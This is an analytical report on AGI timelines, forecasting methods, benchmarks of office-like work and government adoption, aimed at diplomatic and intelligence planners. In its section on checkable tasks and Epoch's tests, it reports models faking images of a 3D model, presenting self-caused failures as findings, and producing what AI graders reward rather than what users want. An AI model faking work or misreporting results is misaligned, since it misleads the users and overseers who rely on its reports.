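Those who expect continued progress to lead to AGI often cite what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson", which is that more computing power has improved AI more reliably than researchers' own ideas about how thinking works. On this view, researchers don't need to know exactly what today's systems lack, because larger systems have tended to gain abilities that smaller ones lacked.

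But the trend may not last. Sarma and colleagues accept that their analysis for RAND largely assumes continued investment and improvement. They list possible causes of another "AI winter", including a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit and a public backlash. AI could keep the trend going by taking over AI research, but early evidence in Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) suggests that it cannot do so yet.

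Critics of present methods think that scale alone will not produce general intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) accepts that larger language models do better on benchmarks, but argues that this does not show they meet the structural requirements of general intelligence, because the benchmarks test only some of those requirements. This is logically correct, but a test's failure to establish an ability does not show that the ability is absent. To make a testable prediction, critics must name a task that systems of the present kind will keep failing.

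Test results from 2026 count against such predictions. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data, and that skill does not imply a general capacity to reason (*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026). His ARC-AGI tests therefore use unfamiliar puzzles. When the third version came out in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that leading models scored under 1%. By November, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

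Critics have also doubted that AI can learn from experience. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models were the first to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game. Ten games is still far less experience than a three-year posting, in which an officer slowly learns whose promises to discount. The critics may still be partly right, but their case is weaker than it was in 2025.

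### Whether there is one general ability

Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without referring to this work. If machines have no such common factor, their skills could come in almost any combination.

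There is some evidence that AI models' abilities are uneven. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics on Epoch AI's indices, which combine many benchmarks, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Those gaps are small. Mowshowitz describes a larger one in GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, a weakness that would be serious in a diplomat.

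None of this makes AGI impossible. The definition is based on what tasks a system can do, so a machine with a thousand unrelated skills would qualify if they covered everything. But one skill would be weaker evidence of another. We expect a gifted mathematician to be able to follow a legal argument because human abilities tend to go together. If a machine's abilities don't, its ability to prove a theorem is little evidence of how well it would judge a foreign minister's intentions.

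### How security analysts handle the question

Many security analysts avoid the dispute by treating AGI as a contingency. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds. Planners look for scenarios that are plausible and consequential and that require preparation, and Sarma and colleagues would treat AGI the same way. RAND's list of five security problems follows a similar approach. The plausibility test matters because it rules out events such as an alien landing, which would also be consequential. There is more reason to consider AGI plausible, including heavy investment by people who stand to lose their money.

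Weisiger declines to say how likely AGI is and asks only what would follow for war if someone built it. That argument still requires a description of the system. Weisiger expects an early military AGI to have blind spots that enemies could exploit, because current AI solves hard problems and then makes basic mistakes. But a system that still made such mistakes might not be AGI under the broad definition, so some of the reassurance Weisiger offers comes from assuming a weaker system.

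In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press in February, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade, and sorts opinion into three camps. "Boomers" think AI will hit some limit, such as a shortage of training data, and remain a tool under human control. "Doomers" expect AGI to enslave or destroy humanity, or an authoritarian state to build it first and use it against everyone else. "Groomers" think AGI is unstoppable but could bring a paradise if people manage it carefully.

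The labels combine the question of whether AGI will arrive with the question of whether it will be good. Doomers and groomers both expect AGI but disagree about whether it will be good, and only boomers doubt that it will arrive. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but would change war only moderately does not fit clearly into any camp.

Zweibelson also predicts that once a machine produces a doctoral dissertation that competes with human ones, humanity will "quickly enter into AGI territory", because the machine's operators could run 1,000 copies and use the new knowledge to improve it. By autumn 2026, AI had solved mathematical problems much harder than those in a typical dissertation, but the predicted shift to AGI had not followed. A few months is too short to refute the prediction. But a competitive dissertation now looks less useful as a marker, because a machine may produce one in mathematics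 long before it can produce one in diplomatic history.

### When "if it comes" is sound reasoning

An argument about what AGI would do can be sound even if AGI is never developed, and governments can plan for AGI without knowing when it might arrive. The likelihood of AGI matters when acting on the argument would have serious downsides if AGI did not arrive.

Suppose an intelligence agency expects that AGI, if it comes, will write most assessments. It could spend 1 unit now on a way to check a machine's work, which would save 50 units if AGI arrived. That is worthwhile if the chance of AGI is above 2%. It could also close its school for new analysts, which would save 10 units if AGI arrived and cost 40 if it did not. That makes sense only if the chance is above 80%, where the expected saving (0.8 × 10) equals the expected cost (0.2 × 40). Both proposals assume that AGI would write most assessments,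 but an agency that put the chance of AGI at 30% should accept only the first.

A change in the definition of AGI can also hide a weak premise. Zweibelson uses both "AGI" and "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every relevant domain, and argues that ordinary military planning could not manage it. That may well be true, but evidence that AI will soon match a competent official does not show that such an intellect is near. A reader can check for this problem by replacing "AGI" with its definition wherever it appears and seeing whether the argument still holds. A reader can also check whether "if" becomes "when" without any new evidence.

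### Tests close to office work

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, tests whether AI agents can finish real paid projects without help. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, in 23 fields that include architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The table shows how often they judged the work acceptable. The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

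| Date | System | Projects of acceptable quality |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models explain only part of the rise. In July the testers added a second agent that played a demanding client, checking the files against the brief and sending the work back for correction. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. A ministry could organise its drafting in the same way, but short tasks will not necessarily be automated first. In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that this pattern did not hold on the index.

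Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, which is closer to an analyst's. In October, it graded the output against the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of those standards on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgement.

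GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their word limits so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This kind of mistake would be especially dangerous in an intelligence agency, where an analyst might report that a tank brigade had gone silent when the agency's own receiver was broken.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

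The result slightly understates what Fable 5.1 can do, because Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task that the system usually did acceptably. Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers remove each task that a system masters, it will always appear to fail at everything that remains.

RAND's forecasting report is itself a small test of whether AI can do policy work. Sarma and colleagues had models from late 2025 write most of the text, while people directed, checked and revised it. The drafts contained citations to papers that did not exist, outdated facts and claims that overstated their sources' confidence. The researchers still think the method helped a small team produce a more comprehensive and rigorous report in less time.

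Some other professions have their own benchmarks. The best model scores 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in banking, corporate law and consulting in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which the company built with its own experts. Government gets less attention. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they deliberately left government out of their new benchmark to cover the fields where they expect the best models to matter most.

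### Checkable and open-ended tasks

GPT-6 Astra performs unevenly across different kinds of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The model produced acceptable work on about 21% of the freelance projects and did not fully meet the employee standard on any of Epoch's tasks. These tests measure different things, but a person who did that well in mathematics would probably have done better on the office work.

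Part of the explanation is that mathematicians can check a proof. Suppose a system has only a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If it makes 10,000 independent attempts, it is almost certain to succeed at least once, and a proof checker will find the successes. Now suppose the task is to plan an end to a border dispute, with the same odds and number of attempts, and that a reviewer recognises every good plan but also approves 5% of the bad ones. The reviewer would approve about ten good plans and 500 bad ones, so only about 2% of the approved plans would be good. Extra computing power helps much less when nobody can reliably recognise the right answer.

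Being able to check answers also matters in training. Developers can reward a model millions of times for correct proofs or working programs, but a foreign ministry has far fewer outcomes for a model to learn from.

Developers could use AI to grade open-ended work, but AI graders are unreliable. When the testers of the Remote Labor Index tried AI graders, the graders overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, 新智元 reports. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked its pictures of a three-dimensional model, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the model. Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. A system trained with AI graders to write policy papers might learn to sound balanced and well sourced without giving better advice.

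There is also evidence that progress spreads to tasks a computer can't check immediately. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which includes work such as animation that no computer can certify as good, rose more than sixteenfold in about 13 months. AI teams have also roughly matched professional forecasters on public questions, whose answers arrive only after a delay. But clients can look at an animation and forecasters eventually learn what happened, whereas a minister who follows advice to delay sanctions never sees what would have happened without the delay.

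A ministry could still learn a good deal about how well an AI system plans from its routine work. If it asks other governments for support in hundreds of minor votes each year, it could choose at random whether the system or its officers plan each approach, and have diplomats deliver them all. If the officers' plans succeed half the time, the ministry would need almost 400 approaches of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 60%. That is feasible over a few years for minor votes, but there are too few comparable wars to run the same test on them.

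For rare decisions, the evidence would have to be indirect. The most persuasive evidence would be successive models, with no special training in diplomacy, improving at these routine approaches as their scores in mathematics and programming rose. That improvement cannot be taken for granted. In Epoch's November results, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on its general index of benchmarks but 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.

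## When it might arrive and when governments would use it

A foreign ministry that recruits a 25-year-old in 2026 may employ that person until the 2060s, so it needs some idea of when machines might be able to do the job. It also needs to know how long it would take to start using them, which depends more on governments than on AI companies.

### Reading a forecast

Before relying on a claim such as "experts expect AGI by 2047," a ministry should find out what event the experts meant by AGI, who they were, when they answered, what they had to assume, and how anyone would determine whether the event had happened.

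The date comes from the survey that Grace and colleagues analysed, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 AI researchers answered in October 2023. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance that they could do every occupation came only by 2116. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different participants answered the two questions, so individuals did not contradict themselves, but the wording clearly had a large effect. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since the respondents had not seen the systems released in the past three years.

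The forecast also assumes that science continues "without major negative disruption". AI Impacts stated this condition with its 2022 results, and the 2023 questions were nearly identical. A war over Taiwan that destroyed chip factories would break this condition, so the forecast leaves out one of the risks a foreign minister most needs to consider.

Even the headline year depends on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three probabilities, each paired with a year. Analysts fit a curve to each respondent's answers and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps involve judgement. Giving equal weight to the questions about tasks and occupations, Adamczewski found that the median respondent put the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of respondents gave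 probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. The same survey can therefore produce a headline of "50% by 2047" or "20% by 2048".

### How forecasters arrive at a date

In a 2026 RAND review, Sarma and colleagues compare four main forecasting methods. Surveys draw on people who know the technology, and repeating them shows how opinion changes. But people who expect AI to succeed may be more likely to work on it, which could bias the results. Forecasters have also tended to say AGI is 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked, although the evidence for this pattern is limited. An analysis of 95 old predictions could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from forecasts that had already failed.

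Prediction markets and forecasting platforms combine many people's estimates and react to news within days. On Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. These platforms have a good record on clear, short-term questions, but questions about AGI are long-term and hard to define. In a prediction market, someone who bets correctly on 2045 has to wait 19 years to be paid, so few people bet much, and a rich investor in AI companies could move the price. Platforms also have to choose an event they can check, which is usually narrower than AGI and therefore likely to happen sooner.

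Computing-power models estimate how much computation a human brain does, then predict when developers could afford to train a system with a comparable amount. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, the most influential, gave a median of about 2050, while versions using newer data give dates around 2030. Estimates of the brain's computation differ enormously, and the effect on the predicted date depends on how fast computing power grows. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. If it continues to grow fivefold a year, an error of a factor of 1,000 about the brain moves the date by a little over four years. If growth slows to 1.5-fold a year because money or electricity runs short, the same error moves it by 17 years. Nobody has shown that a system with as much computing power as a brain would be as capable as one.

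Extrapolating a trend requires no guesses about the brain. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, for an AI agent to have a 50% chance of completing it. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours late in 2025. Reaching a 40-hour working week would take three more doublings, which at the old rate would take 21 months, until about September 2027. If each doubling took four months, it would take a year. The method assumes that the trend will continue. It also relies on software tasks, most of which a computer can check, and on a 50% success rate, which would be far too low for an embassy.

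Forecasters can combine these methods, but they may end up predicting something other than AGI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revises the AI Futures Project's model, which originally used METR's measurements to predict an "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its arrival might make little immediate difference to a foreign ministry.

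Sarma and colleagues rate the direction of change in forecasts as a robust signal and the specific years as a weak one. Forecasts from surveys, platforms and models have all moved earlier since about 2020. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many forecasters read the same news and each other's work.

### The latest dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May. The panel includes superforecasters, most of whom qualified by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

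The institute described AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost up to five times as much as human labour. One that did a political officer's desk work for three times the officer's salary would be within that limit, but would fail the 2023 survey's requirement to be cheaper than human workers.

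Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Readers can easily mistake this forecast of the panel's opinion for a forecast of AGI's arrival. If the panel were slow to accept that AGI existed, the forecast date would be later than the real one. The Forecasting Research Institute changed its description of an earlier question of this kind after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* objected.

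The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. That date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, rather than 50%. The table applies the same calculation to the other dates.

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives this century | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
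| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of the century | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is roughly 2057 or 2058. All these products are approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their conditional median was 2047, which implies a 40% overall chance by that year.

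In the autumn of 2026, several prominent people gave much earlier dates. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports a forecast by another DeepMind co-founder. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in November.

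| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 50% by 2050, if it happens this century |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 50% by 2047, if it happens this century |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
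| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |

The forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. Legg's "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can, which is a much lower bar than beating top professionals in every occupation. But Hassabis and Patel describe something close to the panel's AGI, or more demanding, and still expect it decades sooner. The panel also answered before AI proved the Navier–Stokes result in September, and some members may have changed their minds since. Hassabis and Legg work for a company that sells AI, which gives outsiders a reason to discount their forecasts,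 though they know about systems the public has not seen.

### How recent forecasts turned out

It is too early to check forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but the dates of several shorter-term forecasts have passed. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, when company leaders predicted something would happen in six months, it generally took six to 18 months.

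Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI solved one less than two years after the survey.

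Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by now. Todd may have overestimated revenue, predicting $225 billion a year for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published in April 2025, imagined AI taking over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, a rate at which a year's predicted progress takes 16 months. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, since most others underestimated the pace by a wider margin.

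This is good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI's sales and its progress in mathematics and programming. It is weaker evidence that 2050 is too late for AGI. Many of the questions depend on the same burst of progress, so a forecaster who misjudged it would miss several at once, and none is about whether AI can judge a foreign minister's intentions. Forecasters may also overcorrect. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* found that, in a group of well-known forecasters, only Todd moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

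### From arrival to use

Sarma and colleagues separate the date when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the dates when organisations deploy it widely and when it measurably changes economies or the balance of power. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

The adoption lag is the time between when a system can do a task and when an institution relies on it for that task. American manufacturing took two to four decades to become measurably more productive after factories began adopting electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a ministry around one.

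Security approval is often the first delay. If a ministry takes 18 months to approve a model for secret files and its supplier releases a better one every four months, four newer models will be out by the time officers get the approved one. The ministry could shorten this delay by approving the secure computers that run the models and giving each new model a shorter test. It would still have to decide which secrets each copy of the model could access.

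Buying the system takes time too. AGI could write the tender in minutes, but a ministry with an annual budget may have to wait months for the money, and a losing bidder may appeal. If the law requires an official to approve a decision, only the legislature can change that law, even if AGI drafts the amendment.

Governments may take longest to trust AGI with rare and serious decisions. An office can check a month of translations within a month, but an intelligence service that wants five years of scored forecasts before relying on a warning system has to wait five years, however capable the system is.

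Recent experience suggests that governments can sometimes adopt AI quickly. Nearly all American diplomatic posts were using StateChat within four years of ChatGPT's release. American intelligence managers were still restricting generative AI in early 2024, but in July 2025 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told The Washington Times (2025) that the agency was "bringing models onto the high side", meaning its classified networks. He said that officers who did not use them in their daily work would not succeed there.

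Widespread use does not prove that the work has improved. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which experienced programmers using AI tools from early 2025 took 19% longer but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools are much better now, but the trial is a reason to be careful with surveys like the State Department's, which relied on users' own judgments of whether StateChat saved them time.

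The CIA plans for its officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, by about 2036. If Legg is right, minimal AGI will probably exist at least eight years before then, which makes the plan look slow. On the expert panel's figures, the chance of AGI by 2036 is below 20%, so the agents would probably be less capable than AGI. Officers can usefully supervise such agents, as they already supervise junior staff.

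A lag between AGI's arrival and its adoption also lowers the odds that a planner should use for a given date. The panel's answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. If a ministry would need 11 years after AGI arrives to rely on it, the chance that it will do so by 2050 is only 20%.

The lag could also be shorter than the public dates suggest. The panel's definition requires a system that is on sale, but a government may learn about or get access to a system before it goes on sale. Defense One reported in April 2026 that American intelligence agencies were discussing what a powerful Anthropic model that was not yet public might mean for cyber operations.

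### Whether institutions or rivals set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they expect the pace of that transformation to depend mainly on people and organisations. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

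When slow drug testing is a bottleneck, Kapoor and colleagues ask whether drugs could be tested faster. A foreign ministry could ask the same about how it clears papers. If nine departments clear every paper because each once missed something important, the ministry might let six of them see only the papers that affect them. Kapoor and colleagues also value institutions as a source of stability, so they would not want a ministry to remove every delay.

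Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. These results are evidence about current systems, whereas AGI would by definition close the gap. The argument about institutions does not depend on the gap, because a ministry would still need time to find out that it had closed.

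*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention in areas where mistakes have serious consequences, largely for safety reasons. The Pentagon already used Maven heavily in the war with Iran, although military planning seems to be one of those areas.

The usual reply is that rivalry would shorten this delay. Sarma and colleagues describe the view that commercial and geopolitical competition would push organisations to adopt highly capable AI quickly, and that such systems could solve many of their own deployment problems. For example, an AGI could standardise an agency's files, prepare the security paperwork and train the staff. A minister who learned that a rival's diplomats could revise a proposal in an hour would have a strong reason to approve this work.

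Rivalry can speed up anything that a government controls by itself, such as its budget, its internal rules and the order in which it approves systems. It cannot shorten the wait to compare five years of forecasts with events, or make another state accept a machine as an ambassador. A government in a hurry may decide not to wait for the forecasts, which would shorten the lag but leave the ministry relying on a system before it knew whether the system was trustworthy.

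Being first may also matter less than using AI well. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats military and intelligence adoption as a separate race from the one to build AGI. The benefits of adoption would build up over years, and accidents would reduce them. Suppose one state adopts AGI at once, gains 10 units of benefit a year and loses 6 to accidents, leaving 4. Another waits three years to prepare, then gains 10 a year and loses only 2, leaving 8. After six years, both have 24 units, and from then on the slower state is ahead. Jackson wants states to treat managing AI's risks as a way to compete. However, the prospect of a later lead will not reassure a state that fears losing a war in the second year.

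### What officials have said about timing

American officials have generally prepared for AGI without committing to a date. In the July 2025 interview, Ellis said it was "still unclear" when AGI might arrive, but that it could be "a true game changer, if it emerges". The CIA's main aim was to avoid being surprised. Its science directorate, its laboratories and In-Q-Tel, the investment fund that serves American intelligence agencies, were looking at a wide range of approaches to AGI, not only larger language models.

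Congress has similarly required the Pentagon to study and plan for AGI without committing it to a view of when AGI will come. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, whose tasks include analysing technologies that could lead to AGI. The congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 went much further, because a crash programme makes little sense unless AGI might be fairly near.

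Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose triggers for revisiting their plans, so they don't have to agree on when AGI will arrive. Their examples are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI that does more than half of AI research. In 2026 AI translated a 500,000-line program, which arguably meets the first trigger, so a government that adopted these triggers when the review appeared might already have had to revisit its plans. A foreign ministry would need triggers closer to its own work. For example, it might reconsider its recruitment if an AI system predicted other governments' votes more accurately than its desk officers did for two years in a row.

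They also point out that a forecast alone does not help anyone choose between policies. A minister who hears that there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 still doesn't know whether export controls, a treaty or more spending would change that figure. A more useful forecast would give the chance with and without each policy.

### Dependence on a supplier

A government can also lose a system it has already adopted. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its ban on using its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Defense One, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company's products a "supply chain risk", and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to phase them out. As of April, Anthropic was challenging the decision in court. The Pentagon prepared to move its classified AI work to other models by October.

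The two sides' positions raise the question of who decides how a state uses AI. A government can argue that elected leaders and the law, not a private company, should set the limits on surveillance and weapons. A company can argue that it should not have to supply a product for uses it considers dangerous or wrong. AGI would make this conflict more serious, because the same system might be writing assessments, planning operations and drafting diplomatic messages when either side ended the contract.

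The adoption lag would then partly start again, because staff would have to learn where the replacement made mistakes. Ellis said in April that the CIA wanted several suppliers so that "the whims of a single company" could not restrict its work, Defense One reported. Having several would protect the agency from a dispute with one supplier, but the agency would have to approve, test and pay for each model, and several suppliers might refuse the same request.
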